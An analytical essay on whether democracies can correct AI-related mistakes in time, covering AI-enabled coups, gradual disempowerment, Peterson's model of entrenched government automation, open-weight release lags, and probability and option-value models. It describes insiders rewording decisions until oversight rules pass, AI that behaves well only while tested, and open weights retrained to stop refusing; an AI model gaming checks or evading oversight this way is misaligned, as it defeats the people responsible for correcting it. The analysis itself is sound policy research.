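The early signs are mostly administrative. A government might dismiss inspectors and military lawyers while automating the units they oversaw, or buy systems whose instructions a single office can change without leaving a record. A company might let only a handful of people use its strongest model and refuse to name them. Davidson sees an early version of this pattern in DOGE, the cost-cutting programme that Elon Musk led for the Trump administration, although it mostly cut jobs rather than handing them to AI.

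The main reason to doubt that a coup could rely on autonomous weapons is that no army is known to have enough of them to hold a capital against its own human soldiers, and buying enough would take years. A plotter who had automated only some units could still face opposition from the rest. This is reassuring for the next few years, but less so afterwards, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stayed in their barracks.

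An AI system could also be a better guard against coups than a soldier. Soldiers have helped plotters carry out more than 200 successful coups since 1950. Davidson wants governments to install only systems that would refuse some instructions, and nobody could bribe such a system or threaten its family. But the protection lasts only as long as someone other than the leader controls the system's training. A president who can have it retrained can make it obey, which would be much harder to do with ten thousand officers.

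### Citizens whom the state no longer needs

Citizens can also lose power without anyone plotting to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that governments heed their citizens both because of elections and because they need people to pay taxes, staff offices, enforce laws and fight wars. Even dictators need guards who will work for them, and states that needed skilled workers and willing soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights.

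AI could weaken the second reason one step at a time. Companies replace workers with AI to keep up with competitors, so wages shrink and the state collects more of its revenue from AI profits. Automated surveillance and policing make strikes and protests less of a threat. Officials rely on AI to draft and interpret laws, which become too complicated for most people to follow. Elections continue, but at each step voters have less leverage between elections, and a government risks a little less by ignoring them.

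Taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income would give people money again, but it might make this problem worse. Kulveit and colleagues point out that citizens would then depend on the government for their income, while the government would no longer need them.

Their closest comparison is with "rentier states", which get most of their income from sources such as oil rather than from taxing their citizens. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, makes the same comparison and claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are high-income countries. The real situation of Saudi citizens fits the argument better, because their government has long given them cheap fuel and public jobs, and they cannot vote it out.

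Political scientists disagree about how much of this is due to oil. Michael Ross found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that countries that depend on oil exports tend to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and reported in 2011 that rising oil income did not generally make them more autocratic. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. An established democracy might therefore survive a shift to AI revenue. But Norway's citizens still do the country's work and pay high taxes, and they might do neither in the future that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

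Many countries would not receive the AI revenue. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) distinguishes countries that own the AI from those, such as the United Kingdom, that rent it from abroad. Suppose a British firm employs a bookkeeper at a total cost of £60,000 a year, of which £20,000 goes to the state in taxes. The firm replaces her with an American AI service for a licence fee of £40,000, which leaves the country. The £20,000 the firm saves is extra profit, and the state taxes it at 25% and receives £5,000. The government has lost three quarters of its revenue from the job, so it needs its remaining taxpayers more than before. The rentier comparison fits the United States much better than Britain, whose problem would be dependence on suppliers that its voters cannot remove.

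Kulveit and colleagues don't say how soon humanity could lose control to AI, but they quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who puts the chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AGI and dies out as a result at 50%, with most of that risk falling between 2030 and 2040. Few estimates are more alarming, and even this one leaves time for several elections. Voters might not use them to change course, because in the milder version of the scenario people grow richer while they lose influence, and prosperous voters have little reason to worry.

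Economic statistics would show some of the change. Kulveit and colleagues note that workers have received about 60% of American national income for over a century, so a lasting fall well below that level would be a serious sign. They also suggest tracking how many major business decisions AI systems make, how complicated legislation becomes, and how far AI takes part in lobbying.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, gives the simplest reply, that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Pensioners are some evidence for this view. Most do no paid work, yet democratic governments are careful not to offend them, because they vote in large numbers. But pensioners live among working people who share many of their interests and will one day retire. No country has yet had an electorate in which hardly anyone could withhold anything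 but a vote, so it is unknown how much power voting alone would give people.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a more thorough objection. He writes that in the gradual scenarios every feedback loop makes matters worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He objects that real people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, which can reverse a trend. The local votes against data centres in November 2026 are an example of such resistance, at a time when AI had taken over only a small part of the economy. Jedlička does not expect the resistance to be peaceful or orderly. He uses the term "social singularity" for a breakdown of social continuity that people's expectations of advanced AI could cause before the technology arrives.

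His criticism is convincing for the early stages, when people still have jobs and can strike. It is weaker for the later stages, because by then the automation that Kulveit and colleagues describe would have made strikes and protests less effective too. If both are right, the outcome depends on whether people resist while resistance can still put pressure on someone.

### Systems that are hard to take out

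The British scholar David Collingridge described a general form of this timing problem, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits have grown up around it, and change has become slow and expensive. In 1925, for example, there was little evidence against leaded petrol, and by the 1970s engines and refineries depended on it.

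Automation in government can make mistakes slower to discover as well as harder to correct. From 2016, Australia's Robodebt scheme used a simple computer program to estimate welfare recipients' incomes from averaged tax records, and demanded money back from those who seemed to have been overpaid. Recipients had to prove the program wrong, sometimes with payslips several years old. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) argues that this silenced complaints that would have overwhelmed an office run by people, until the scale of the injustice forced a Royal Commission. But a court case brought results before the commission began in 2022, after a change of government. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that one of the debts was unlawful, and it stopped the practice that month. Correction took about three years and was possible because the agency could still assess incomes in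 other ways.

Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, asks what happens when the next government is worse than the one that installed the AI system. He uses a mathematical model with three stages and no data. Lawmakers first set safeguards, such as limits on who can use the system and a fast way to appeal. A government acting in good faith then brings in AI to save money or cope with a crisis. Finally, a new leader, who may want to weaken democracy, inherits the system.

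Peterson assumes that officials cannot act directly on an AI system's uncertain judgements, so they turn them into fixed rules under which a proposed decision either passes or goes back for checking. Such rules make open abuse easier to detect, but a dishonest government can learn them too. Its staff can submit a harmful decision and reword it each time the system flags it, until it passes.

If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

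1 − (1 − q)^(m × n)

where q is the chance that a single attempt passes and lasts long enough to do damage, m is the number of attempts at each decision point, and n is the number of decision points. Take an invented q of 1%. With 20 attempts at a single decision point, the chance is about 18%. If the government has extended the same system to ten such points, it is 87%. A loophole found in one ministry may also work in another that uses the same software, in which case the formula understates the danger.

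Peterson's main result is that making AI easier to supervise can also make it easier to exploit. The first rules and records reduce the total risk by deterring open abuse. After that, further standardisation adds little deterrence but still helps insiders learn what overseers will let through, and beyond some point it can raise the risk. In his model, records that help only the overseers always reduce the risk, so he does not conclude that governments should keep fewer records. But reforms that improve records also tend to make rules more predictable, which helps insiders.

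In an extension of the model, a crisis pushes the use of AI above the level of risk that people would normally accept, and a democratic government later tries to repair the damage. Suppose ten agencies share one set of rules, and the risk becomes acceptable only if six of them get separate rules. Each separation costs more than the last. If the fifth costs more than the government thinks it is worth, it stops at four. This reduces the risk, but the next leader still inherits a system that is too easy to exploit.

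This holds only if the first steps of repair are worth their cost and the steps needed to reach safety are not. Under Peterson's formula, the benefit of repair grows as the work proceeds, although he writes that it shrinks. In the example above, cutting the number of attempts from 200 to 150 lowers the chance of success from 87% to 78%, while cutting it from 100 to 50 lowers it from 63% to 39%. The government would therefore stop partway only if costs rose faster than these benefits. In the model, the government also decides only once how much to repair, whereas a real parliament can resume the work every year.

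It is unclear how long a government has before it becomes dependent, but this probably depends more on staffing than on software. An agency can reverse a pilot project in weeks, but not after it has let its caseworkers go, as the imagined pension office did. A crisis shortens the time because it lets governments skip their usual checks. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) recommends that laws on emergency AI systems include an expiry date, so that a temporary power does not become permanent by default. The Enabling Act also had an expiry date, but such a date helps only while there is still an independent parliament to let the law lapse.

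Peterson suggests some signs researchers could look for. After a change of government, more publicly disputed decisions might pass official review, especially in agencies that use AI widely. After a crisis, agencies might keep most of the automation they introduced to deal with it.

The best counter-argument is that AI could itself make repair easier. Government offices often keep outdated software because few people understand it and rewriting it takes years. AI agents that can read and rebuild old code could make replacing it far cheaper, which would weaken Collingridge's dilemma and remove one reason repairs are left incomplete. The agents would do less to restore the judgement of caseworkers who have left.

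### Copies that nobody can recall

A government can order a developer to withdraw a model that runs on the developer's own computers, as the Commerce Department did with two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. Such an order doesn't work if the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers produced in training that encode everything the model can do. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model privately and retrain it to stop refusing requests. The legislature keeps all its formal powers, but no single company could carry out an order to withdraw the model.

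In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers. About a week later, someone posted them on a public forum. Meta asked websites to remove them, but people kept copying them. A developer therefore has days at most to correct a release.

Lawmakers have more time before an open model acquires an ability, because closed models, which only their developers can run, usually acquire it some months earlier. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026; its earlier estimate was three months. Using a different index, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) found in June that the open model GLM-5.2 had matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier.

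Four months may underestimate the lag for the most worrying abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If so, the real average could be closer to eight months.

Even eight months is shorter than a typical parliamentary session, which lasts about a year. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. If Epoch's averages hold, an open model will match its general ability in early January 2027, about when the new Congress first meets, and its hacking ability in March or April. The AI Kill Switch Act could not produce binding rules before April even on its fastest timetable. Models with an ability that legislators first hear about at the start of a session could therefore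 be on thousands of private computers before they vote.

This makes the first closed model with a dangerous ability the most useful early sign, since lawmakers can use it to estimate how long they have. A shrinking lag would be another sign. Lawmakers should also watch for model thefts, because a stolen copy could make the lag irrelevant.

A release that nobody can undo may still be harmless. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that critics should measure how much an open model adds to what people can already do with search engines, existing software and closed models. They found that for many misuses, nobody had done this adequately. A published copy also stays the same unless someone retrains it, while defenders can move on to newer systems. If an open model becomes able to find a certain kind of software flaw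 in April, companies may have had months to repair such flaws with a better closed model. This advantage is much smaller against a biological weapon, since people cannot patch their bodies like software.

Open weights also make the coup that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe less likely. Such a coup is easiest when a few people have exclusive use of the strongest systems, and publishing the weights gives their opponents similar tools within months. A legislature that banned publication would need another way to keep those systems from serving only a few people.

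## Calculating whether correction comes in time

A democracy that needs thirty months to correct a mistake will usually succeed if the mistake stays reversible for decades, and usually fail if it becomes permanent within weeks. Between these extremes, the result depends partly on luck, because nobody knows in advance how long the correction will take or when the mistake will become permanent. A simple probability model shows how the odds change, but its values are illustrative because nobody has measured how long a serious mistake about AI stays reversible.

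### The odds of correcting a mistake

Suppose the window for correction lasts w months on average and the correction time is c months on average. In the simplest version, both have a constant hazard, which means that the chance of the window closing, or of a remedy arriving, is the same each month however long people have already waited. If the correction time averages thirty months, a remedy has about a one in thirty chance of arriving in any month. If the window averages six months, it has about a one in six chance of closing. The window is then five times as likely to close as the remedy is to arrive, so correction comes first in one case out of six. In general, the chance that correction comes first is

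w / (w + c)

If President Trump vetoed a bill, his successor could sign it in January 2029, about 30 months after the Hugging Face break-in. With c = 30, the formula gives a 17% chance of success if the window averages six months and 67% if it averages five years.

This formula overstates the chance that a democracy corrects a mistake in time, because a constant hazard allows a remedy to arrive in the first week, before anyone has noticed the mistake. When the window averages six months, the 17% of corrections that succeed take only five months on average, so most of them are much faster than usual. Some real corrections are that fast, as South Korea's was in December 2024. But a correction that needs a new law and trained inspectors has to pass through several stages, each of which takes time.

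The opposite assumption is that correction always takes exactly c months. It then succeeds only if the window stays open that long. If the window still has a constant hazard, the chance of this is

exp(−c / w)

where exp(−x) is 1 divided by e to the power x, and e is about 2.718. With c = 30, the chance is about 0.7% for an average window of six months and 61% for five years.

Most real corrections probably lie between these assumptions. Suppose a correction has seven successive stages that together take thirty months on average. If each stage has a constant hazard and the same average length, the results are much closer to those for a fixed delay.

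| Average window | Constant hazard | Seven stages | Fixed delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 17% | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| 12 months | 29% | 12% | 8% |
| 30 months | 50% | 39% | 37% |
| 60 months | 67% | 62% | 61% |

Whether the delay is assumed to be fixed or variable hardly matters when the window for correction is five years, but it matters a great deal when the window is six months. Correction then succeeds only if it is exceptionally fast, and a fixed delay rules that out.

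Both formulas depend only on the ratio of c to w. Doubling the average window from six months to twelve therefore improves the chance of correction in time as much as halving the correction time from thirty months to fifteen. Either change raises that chance from 17% to 29% with a constant hazard, or from 0.7% to 8% with a fixed delay. A government that cannot speed up its parliament could get the same improvement by keeping mistakes reversible for longer, for instance by running an old computer system alongside its replacement for six more months. Faster correction also reduces the harm done in the meantime, since a remedy that arrives after fifteen months instead of thirty spares people fifteen months of it.

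### What grows during the delay

If the time horizons of AI systems double every four months, as recent estimates suggest, they will double 7.5 times in thirty months, growing by a factor of about 180. A developer whose best system had a 16-hour horizon at the start would end with one that had a horizon of about 2,900 hours, or nearly a year and a half of full-time work. The result depends heavily on the doubling time. At seven months per doubling, METR's original estimate, horizons would grow by a factor of about 20, and at 89 days, by more than 1,200. Nobody knows whether any of these trends will last for thirty months. But even at the slowest of these rates, a law written for today's systems would apply to very different ones by the time it took effect.

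The harm an AI system does depends on what people use it for, what it has access to and how good the defences against it are, so harm does not grow in proportion to measured capability. If the horizon of a bank's AI system becomes 180 times longer, the bank does not lose 180 times as much money to the system's errors.

Some harms also become likely only when an AI system's horizon passes a threshold. Suppose a criminal group would need 400 hours of skilled work to break into a payment network. Growth in the system's horizon from 10 hours to 50 makes little difference to the network's safety, while growth from 200 hours to 800 could make a break-in likely. Further growth might add little risk, because the network is already exposed. A horizon that starts at 16 hours and doubles every four months reaches 400 hours after about 19 months. A remedy that took 30 months would arrive about 11 months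 too late to prevent the first break-in, although it could still prevent later ones.

The odds of correction depend heavily on how capability translates into harm. Both formulas assume a constant monthly risk that the window for correction will close. If that risk is one in sixty, a correction that takes exactly thirty months has a 61% chance of success. If the risk starts at one in sixty but doubles every year, the chance falls to 26%. If it doubled every four months, in step with the time horizon, correction would practically never succeed. Treating a chart of AI capability as a chart of danger implicitly assumes this four-month doubling of risk, for which there is no good evidence. A constant risk is also hard to defend if systems keep gaining abilities that could do permanent damage.

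### The value of waiting

Whether a risk is worth taking depends on the odds of correction, but also on what a government gains by acting and what it could learn by waiting. Economists first worked this out for decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the French economist Claude Henry in the same year, showed that making an irreversible decision before better information arrives carries a loss that is easy to overlook. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the simplest version. Someone has to decide whether to build on a piece of wild land now or later. Nobody yet knows how valuable the land would be if left alone, but they will find out before the later date. A person who builds now can no longer use that knowledge. Economists call the value of keeping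 the choice open "option value" or, in environmental economics, "quasi-option value".

Imagine a government that could let an AI system run the national electricity grid. There is a 90% chance that the system works, which would be worth £100 million. There is a 10% chance that it has a hidden fault, which would cost £1,000 million because the grid could not go back to its old controls. In millions of pounds, installing it now is worth on average

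0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10

A year of trials would reveal the fault. The delay reduces the benefit of a working system from 100 to 95, but if the system is faulty the government simply doesn't install it and loses nothing. Waiting is therefore worth

0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 0 = 85.5

Officials who compared only "install now" with "never install" would reject the system, because −10 is worse than zero, and would miss a gain of 85.5. The irreversible fault is a reason to find out more before installing the system, rather than to give up the technology.

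Now suppose that the grid operator has kept the old controls and can switch back at a total loss of 20. Installing the system now is worth

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 20 = 88

which is better than waiting. The system is no safer than before, but its fault has become much cheaper to undo. Acting now remains the better choice as long as a mistake costs less than 45. With the irreversible loss of 1,000, acting now would be right only if the chance of a fault were below about 0.5%.

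This reasoning doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, as Fisher points out, because the calculation counts every pound equally. But waiting isn't always right. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gave the general rule that an investor should go ahead once deferring a project costs more than the information gained by waiting is expected to be worth. According to Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, the case for delay holds for all-or-nothing decisions even when waiting is costly. Economists have found exceptions when people choose how much to invest, but Narain and colleagues think the genuine ones are unusual and probably unimportant in practice. People also seem to follow the principle to some extent. In a laboratory experiment, Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility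 Effect*, found strong support for Henry's prediction that people commit less when they expect to learn more.

The size of the effect varies by case. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of an OECD handbook on cost-benefit analysis, describes a 2002 study of forests in Costa Rica in which uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how much the forests benefit the rest of the world. A government deciding about AI might likewise find that its estimate of the possible damage matters more than any refinement of the timing.

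People also have to learn something while they wait. If the trials of the grid system find only half of all faults, waiting is worth 35.5 instead of 85.5, because in 5% of cases the government installs a faulty system after a clean trial. If the trials find fewer than about 15% of faults, the government should not install the system even when it passes. Trials of any length would miss the fault in an AI system that behaves well only while people are testing it.

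### Acemoglu and Lensman on gradual adoption

The grid example concerns a single decision, whereas AI is spreading through many industries at once. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies how fast a whole economy should adopt a promising but possibly dangerous technology. In its model, every sector can use either an old technology or a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, such as disinformation that damages democracy or AI-assisted cyberattacks, which the paper calls a "disaster". If there is a disaster, it comes at a random time with a constant hazard. Every sector using the new technology at that time suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become, and some of these sectors cannot switch back.

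In this model people learn by waiting, since each year without a disaster lowers the probability that one is coming. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, that probability starts at 20%, and the average wait is twenty years if a disaster is coming. After twenty years without a disaster, the probability has fallen to about 8%, and after forty to about 3%. After thirty months it has fallen only to 18%, so a short pause would teach people very little.

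A sector should switch to the new technology when

gain in output today > μ × λ × η × loss if stuck

where μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the rate at which it would arrive, and η is the probability that the sector could not switch back. The loss if stuck is the value today of everything the sector would lose from then on.

The example sets λ at 5% a year and η at 50%. In the least dangerous sectors, a disaster would cancel out everything the new technology produces. A stuck sector would permanently lose its output, which is worth fifty times its current annual output at the example's interest and growth rates. The right-hand side therefore starts at 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 50 = 0.25. Even these sectors should wait until the new technology produces 25% more than the old one, or until the probability of a disaster has fallen far enough to justify a smaller gain.

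The best path is gradual adoption, starting in sectors where a disaster would do little damage and moving to more dangerous ones as people become more confident. Adoption typically starts slowly and then speeds up. If the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old, the formula implies that the first sectors switch after about 18 years, and Acemoglu and Lensman report full adoption after about 40.

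If the growth advantage rises to 1.8 points, the least dangerous sectors adopt sooner, after about nine years, but full adoption takes almost 60 years. The most dangerous sectors should wait longer because a more capable technology also does more damage after a disaster, and because most of its benefits lie far in the future, so a few years' delay loses relatively little of them. Private firms would adopt too early, since they do not bear all the damage.

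These results depend heavily on irreversibility. If every sector could switch back, η would be zero and each should adopt the new technology as soon as it was more productive. The results also depend on the size of the damage, which in the example ranges from one to five times the output of the sector concerned. When the damage is smaller than the output, gradual adoption is still best, but faster growth then speeds it up. Acemoglu and Lensman add that faster adoption could be right if regulation prevented misuse, and that there is "a huge amount of uncertainty" about the values their model needs. They chose the initial 20% by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to include lesser disasters as well.

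The model leaves out democratic delay. Once a disaster occurs, everyone recognises it and every sector that can switch back does so immediately. If correction took thirty months instead, those sectors would suffer damage throughout that time, which would strengthen the case for caution. On the other hand, the model has no rival countries, so nobody falls behind by waiting. The technology also improves at the same rate whether or not anyone adopts it, so slow adoption does not reduce the dangers inside the laboratory that develops it.

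The example's growth rates are also very far from those in AI research. Productivity that grows by 3.8% a year rises by only about 10% in thirty months. The forty and sixty years are therefore illustrations, not a timetable for AI.

### Harms that appear only in use

The assumption that people can learn about harms simply by waiting has drawn the most direct criticism. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replies that people discover some harms only by using a technology in the real world. His model has two periods, and the more widely a country adopts AI in the first, the more likely it is to discover any harm before the second.

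Suppose AI would bring a benefit of 100 in each period but has a 30% chance of also doing damage of 400, and that the country values second-period results at 90% of first-period ones. Full adoption in the first period loses 20 on average, since 100 − 0.3 × 400 = −20, but it also reveals whether the technology is harmful. In the 70% of cases where it is safe, the country gains another 90, which adds 63 to the average. The total is 43, so the country should adopt AI at once even though it expects an initial loss.

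This works because the country can abandon AI if it proves harmful. If it had to keep using AI, the 30% of bad cases would add a further average loss of 81, and the total would be −38. Gans finds that a limited start can be best when adoption is irreversible, because it provides some information while keeping the permanent damage small.

Environmental economists had a similar debate decades earlier. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, accept that an oil company may learn whether there is oil off the California coast only by drilling, which strengthens the case for some drilling. But biologists can study the medicinal uses of a forest's plants without anyone clearing the forest. They consider learning without development more common when the uncertainty is about environmental damage. Even when people can learn only by acting, a small step may be enough, such as drilling a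 few exploratory wells.

Some of AI's dangers can be found in testing, but others may appear only in use. The Hugging Face break-in revealed a danger during testing, before any customer had used the model. Much of the harm from Australia's Robodebt scheme came from the burden it put on welfare recipients, which a test on old records could easily have missed. A trial in one regional office might have revealed the problem without exposing the whole country to it. Gans is probably right that some use is necessary, but this is a weak argument for rapid adoption everywhere.

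*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two kinds of learning in one model. A firm decides how far to scale up a technology and cannot scale it down again. It may know more about the dangers than the regulator does, and care less about them. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the regulator gets the best worst-case result, whatever the firm privately knows, by capping the scale at each date and adjusting the cap to new evidence. This regulator can adjust the cap as soon as evidence arrives. If each adjustment needed a new law, the cap would reflect evidence that was months or years old.

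### Unknown windows and the costs of delay

To use any of these formulas, a government would have to know how long its window is. Suppose officials think the average window is equally likely to be 6 or 60 months, and that correction takes exactly 30. Their chance of success is the average of 0.7% and 61%, or about 31%. If they used the midpoint of 33 months instead, they would get 40%, which is too optimistic. The formulas also assume that the window and the correction time are independent. That assumption fails in a seizure of power, because the people who close the window also obstruct the courts and the parliament that might have acted.

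Both formulas also assume that a correction eventually arrives if the window stays open. If a quarter of mistakes are never noticed, the 67% chance for a five-year window falls to 50%. Nobody can estimate the true share from past cases, because unnoticed mistakes do not appear in the records.

Some remedies are mistakes themselves. If only half work and the government must start again after each failure, the average correction time doubles from thirty months to sixty. With a constant hazard, the chance of correcting the problem in time falls from 67% to 50% for a five-year window, and from 17% to 9% for a six-month one. A bad remedy may also be harder to remove than the original problem, especially if it creates a group that profits from it.

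Waiting can also do irreversible harm. The OECD chapter gives the example of climate change. Governments that postpone expensive measures until the science is clearer avoid wasting money they could not recover, but the planet warms in the meantime, and some of the damage is permanent. In AI, if a medical system is delayed by a year, patients it would have saved might die.

The grid example can include such a cost. Suppose there is some chance, during the year of trials, of a catastrophic blackout that the AI system would have prevented, and that this blackout would also cost £1,000 million. If the chance is 5%, waiting is still worth £35.5 million, far better than installing the system now. If it is above about 9.6%, waiting is worse than installing now. Engineers could estimate the risk of a blackout from the grid's past failures, but there are no past cases from which to estimate the risk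 that a hostile government will gain a decisive lead in AI during the year.

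## Whether a democratic AI leader still has an advantage over an authoritarian one

The argument for a democratic lead in AI is that a democracy would be safer with powerful AI than a dictatorship would. That can be true even if democracies correct their mistakes slowly. For example, if a democracy corrected one in six serious mistakes before they became permanent, and its rival corrected one in twenty, the democracy would still be the better choice. The size of its advantage would depend on how many of the mistakes anyone could correct.

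### The size of the advantage

Suppose that a democracy and an autocracy would start with the same expected losses from their mistakes about AI, and that correcting a mistake in time avoids the whole loss. The democracy's advantage, as a share of those losses, is

r × (d − a)

where r is the share of losses that comes from mistakes people can undo, d is the probability that the democracy undoes such a mistake in time, and a is the same probability for the autocracy.

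The democracy's advantage can vary widely, as an example with invented numbers shows. If r is 0.5, d is 0.6 and a is 0.2, the democracy avoids 30% of the expected losses and the autocracy avoids 10%, so the advantage is 20 percentage points. Now suppose AI moves so fast that only a tenth of the losses come from mistakes people can undo. The democracy corrects 17% of these in time and the autocracy corrects 5%. The 17% is the earlier result for a thirty-month correction and an average window of six months. The advantage is then 0.1 × (0.17 − 0.05) = 0.012, or about 1 percentage point.

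The democracy is 3.4 times as likely as the autocracy to correct a mistake in the fast case, and three times as likely in the slower case. But its advantage in the fast case is only about a seventeenth as large as in the slower one, because most of the losses then come from mistakes that nobody can undo.

In the fast case, an advantage of 1% could still matter if the possible losses are catastrophic, but it would disappear if winning the lead made the democracy's expected losses just 1.3% larger. In the slower case, those losses would have to grow by about 29% for the advantage to disappear.

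### How autocracies correct mistakes

The best-known evidence that autocracies correct mistakes badly comes from famines. In *Democracy as a Universal Value* (1999), the economist Amartya Sen argues that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. His main contrast is China's Great Leap Forward, a campaign of forced collectivisation and industrialisation. Nearly 30 million people died in the famine of 1958–61, while the government kept its faulty policies in place for three years. Sen blames this on the lack of opposition parties, multiparty elections and a free press. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the campaign in a private letter to Mao in 1959, Mao dismissed him.

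Myhrvold-Hanssen's *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention* (2003) challenges Sen's rule with the 1966–67 famine in the Indian state of Bihar, when India was already a democracy. Even if the rule holds, famine is a favourable case for democracy, because mass starvation is easy to see and a government can relieve it quickly. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), Sen and the economist Jean Drèze estimated that because India's ordinary death rate was higher than China's, it led to more extra deaths every eight years than the Chinese famine did. Reporters and voters put much less pressure on governments over such slow losses. An AI disaster that fills hospitals would probably get a democracy's attention sooner than one that gradually weakens its institutions.

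China's zero-Covid policy, which relied on lockdowns, mass testing and quarantine, is a more recent example. *Excess mortality in Mainland China after the end of the Zero COVID policy* (Fung, Liang and colleagues, 2026) dates the policy from 23 January 2020 to 7 December 2022. It was defensible at first. *Inferring China’s excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic*, which used web searches about mourning and funerals as a stand-in for death records, estimated that the policy saved about 1.48 million lives while it lasted, and a net 767,000 after counting the wave of deaths that followed. But it is hard to defend the government's later decision to keep the policy without preparing a way out, even as the more infectious Omicron variant was making it unworkable.

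Australia gave up its zero-Covid policy in August 2021 and New Zealand in November, as the political scientist Minxin Pei (2023) points out in *The Sudden End of Zero-Covid*. China took more than a year longer. In March 2022 Xi Jinping told the party's top leaders that "perseverance is victory", and in May he called for a struggle against anyone who questioned the policy. After that, Pei argues, a local official who stocked up on fever medicine or vaccinated more old people risked looking disloyal.

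The reversal itself took days. Nationwide protests broke out on 26 November. Pei infers that Xi made his decision the next day, mainly because of the economic damage and the spread of Omicron. The restrictions were gone by 7 December, and about nine in ten people caught the virus within weeks. Fung and colleagues found national estimates ranging from 0.71 to 1.87 million excess deaths, against an official count of about 81,000 deaths in hospital. The estimates are rough because researchers had no national death records and relied on surveys, obituaries and web searches.

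This doesn't mean that democracies handled the pandemic better overall. The United States, with about a quarter of China's population, lost more than a million people to Covid. The Chinese case is stronger evidence of one particular weakness, that a government able to change course within days can still refuse to do so for a year.

When the Chinese government changed course on COVID, it didn't admit an error. State media attributed the change to a weaker strain of the virus and the success of the three-year battle, according to Huang in *Did China's Street Protests End Harsh COVID Policies?* A government that never admits being wrong has little reason to investigate what went wrong or to compensate anyone. Democratic leaders dislike admitting mistakes too, but their opponents are eager to point them out, and a new government can abandon its predecessor's policy without embarrassing itself.

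Chinese regulators can also act quickly on AI. On 27 December 2025 they released draft rules for AI companions, chatbots that offer continuing emotional contact (Xinhua, *China seeks public feedback on draft rules for anthropomorphic AI services*, 2025). The final rules followed on 10 April 2026 and took effect on 15 July, 200 days after the draft. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that providers may not offer virtual partners or family members to minors and must remind users who show signs of addiction how long they have been talking. The EU's AI Act took 39 months from proposal to entry into force, but it covers far more, and the 200 days exclude the time Chinese officials spent writing the draft. The Chinese rules are also fairly weak, with fines of at most about $30,000.

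The same rules forbid AI companions from generating content that incites subversion of state power or promotes "historical nihilism", the party's term for unwelcome accounts of its past. The rules may therefore correct companies' mistakes quickly while making it harder to discuss the government's mistakes, which could matter more in the case of powerful AI.

If the window for correction is short enough, an autocrat's speed can outweigh his reluctance to admit mistakes. For example, suppose an autocrat admits a fifth of his mistakes and then takes two months on average to correct them, while a democracy admits four fifths but takes thirty months. Assuming a constant hazard and an average window of five years, the autocracy corrects about 19% of its mistakes in time and the democracy 53%. If the window averages six months, the autocracy corrects 15% and the democracy only 13%. These numbers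 are invented, but they illustrate the conditions under which the objection from speed would defeat even the comparative claim. Such conditions might not favour the autocrat in practice, because he is unlikely to admit mistakes that help to keep him in power.

### Preventing mistakes

Democracies may also make fewer serious mistakes in the first place. *Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives the fullest defence of this kind, arguing that markets and democracy remain the best way to govern a world with advanced AI. Goldstein and Salib also defend error correction, which they expect to become more valuable as the future becomes less certain and bad policies become easier to entrench. But voters have less time to remove a policy that is easier to entrench, so correction could become less likely to succeed even as it becomes more valuable.

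Goldstein and Salib's argument about divided power doesn't have this problem. The permanent lock-in that Finnveden and colleagues describe requires a single institution with uncontested military and economic dominance. Goldstein and Salib reply that no such institution has ever existed, and that elections, the separation of powers and individual rights make it hard for one to emerge. For example, if a court stops a president from putting every AI system in the armed forces under his personal command, nobody has to take that command away from him later.

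Sen's evidence fits this reply at least as well as it fits the argument from correction. India got through a severe drought in 1973 without a famine. A government that expects criticism and elections has reason to give people work and wages before they starve, which prevents the disaster that voters would have punished.

Prevention could add much more to the democratic advantage than correction does. If dissent and divided power prevented a tenth of the democracy's expected losses, its advantage in the fast case would rise from about 1% to 11%. Nobody has measured how much they actually prevent. Divided power also blocks good decisions, as when a single senator stopped the bill for an emergency off switch.

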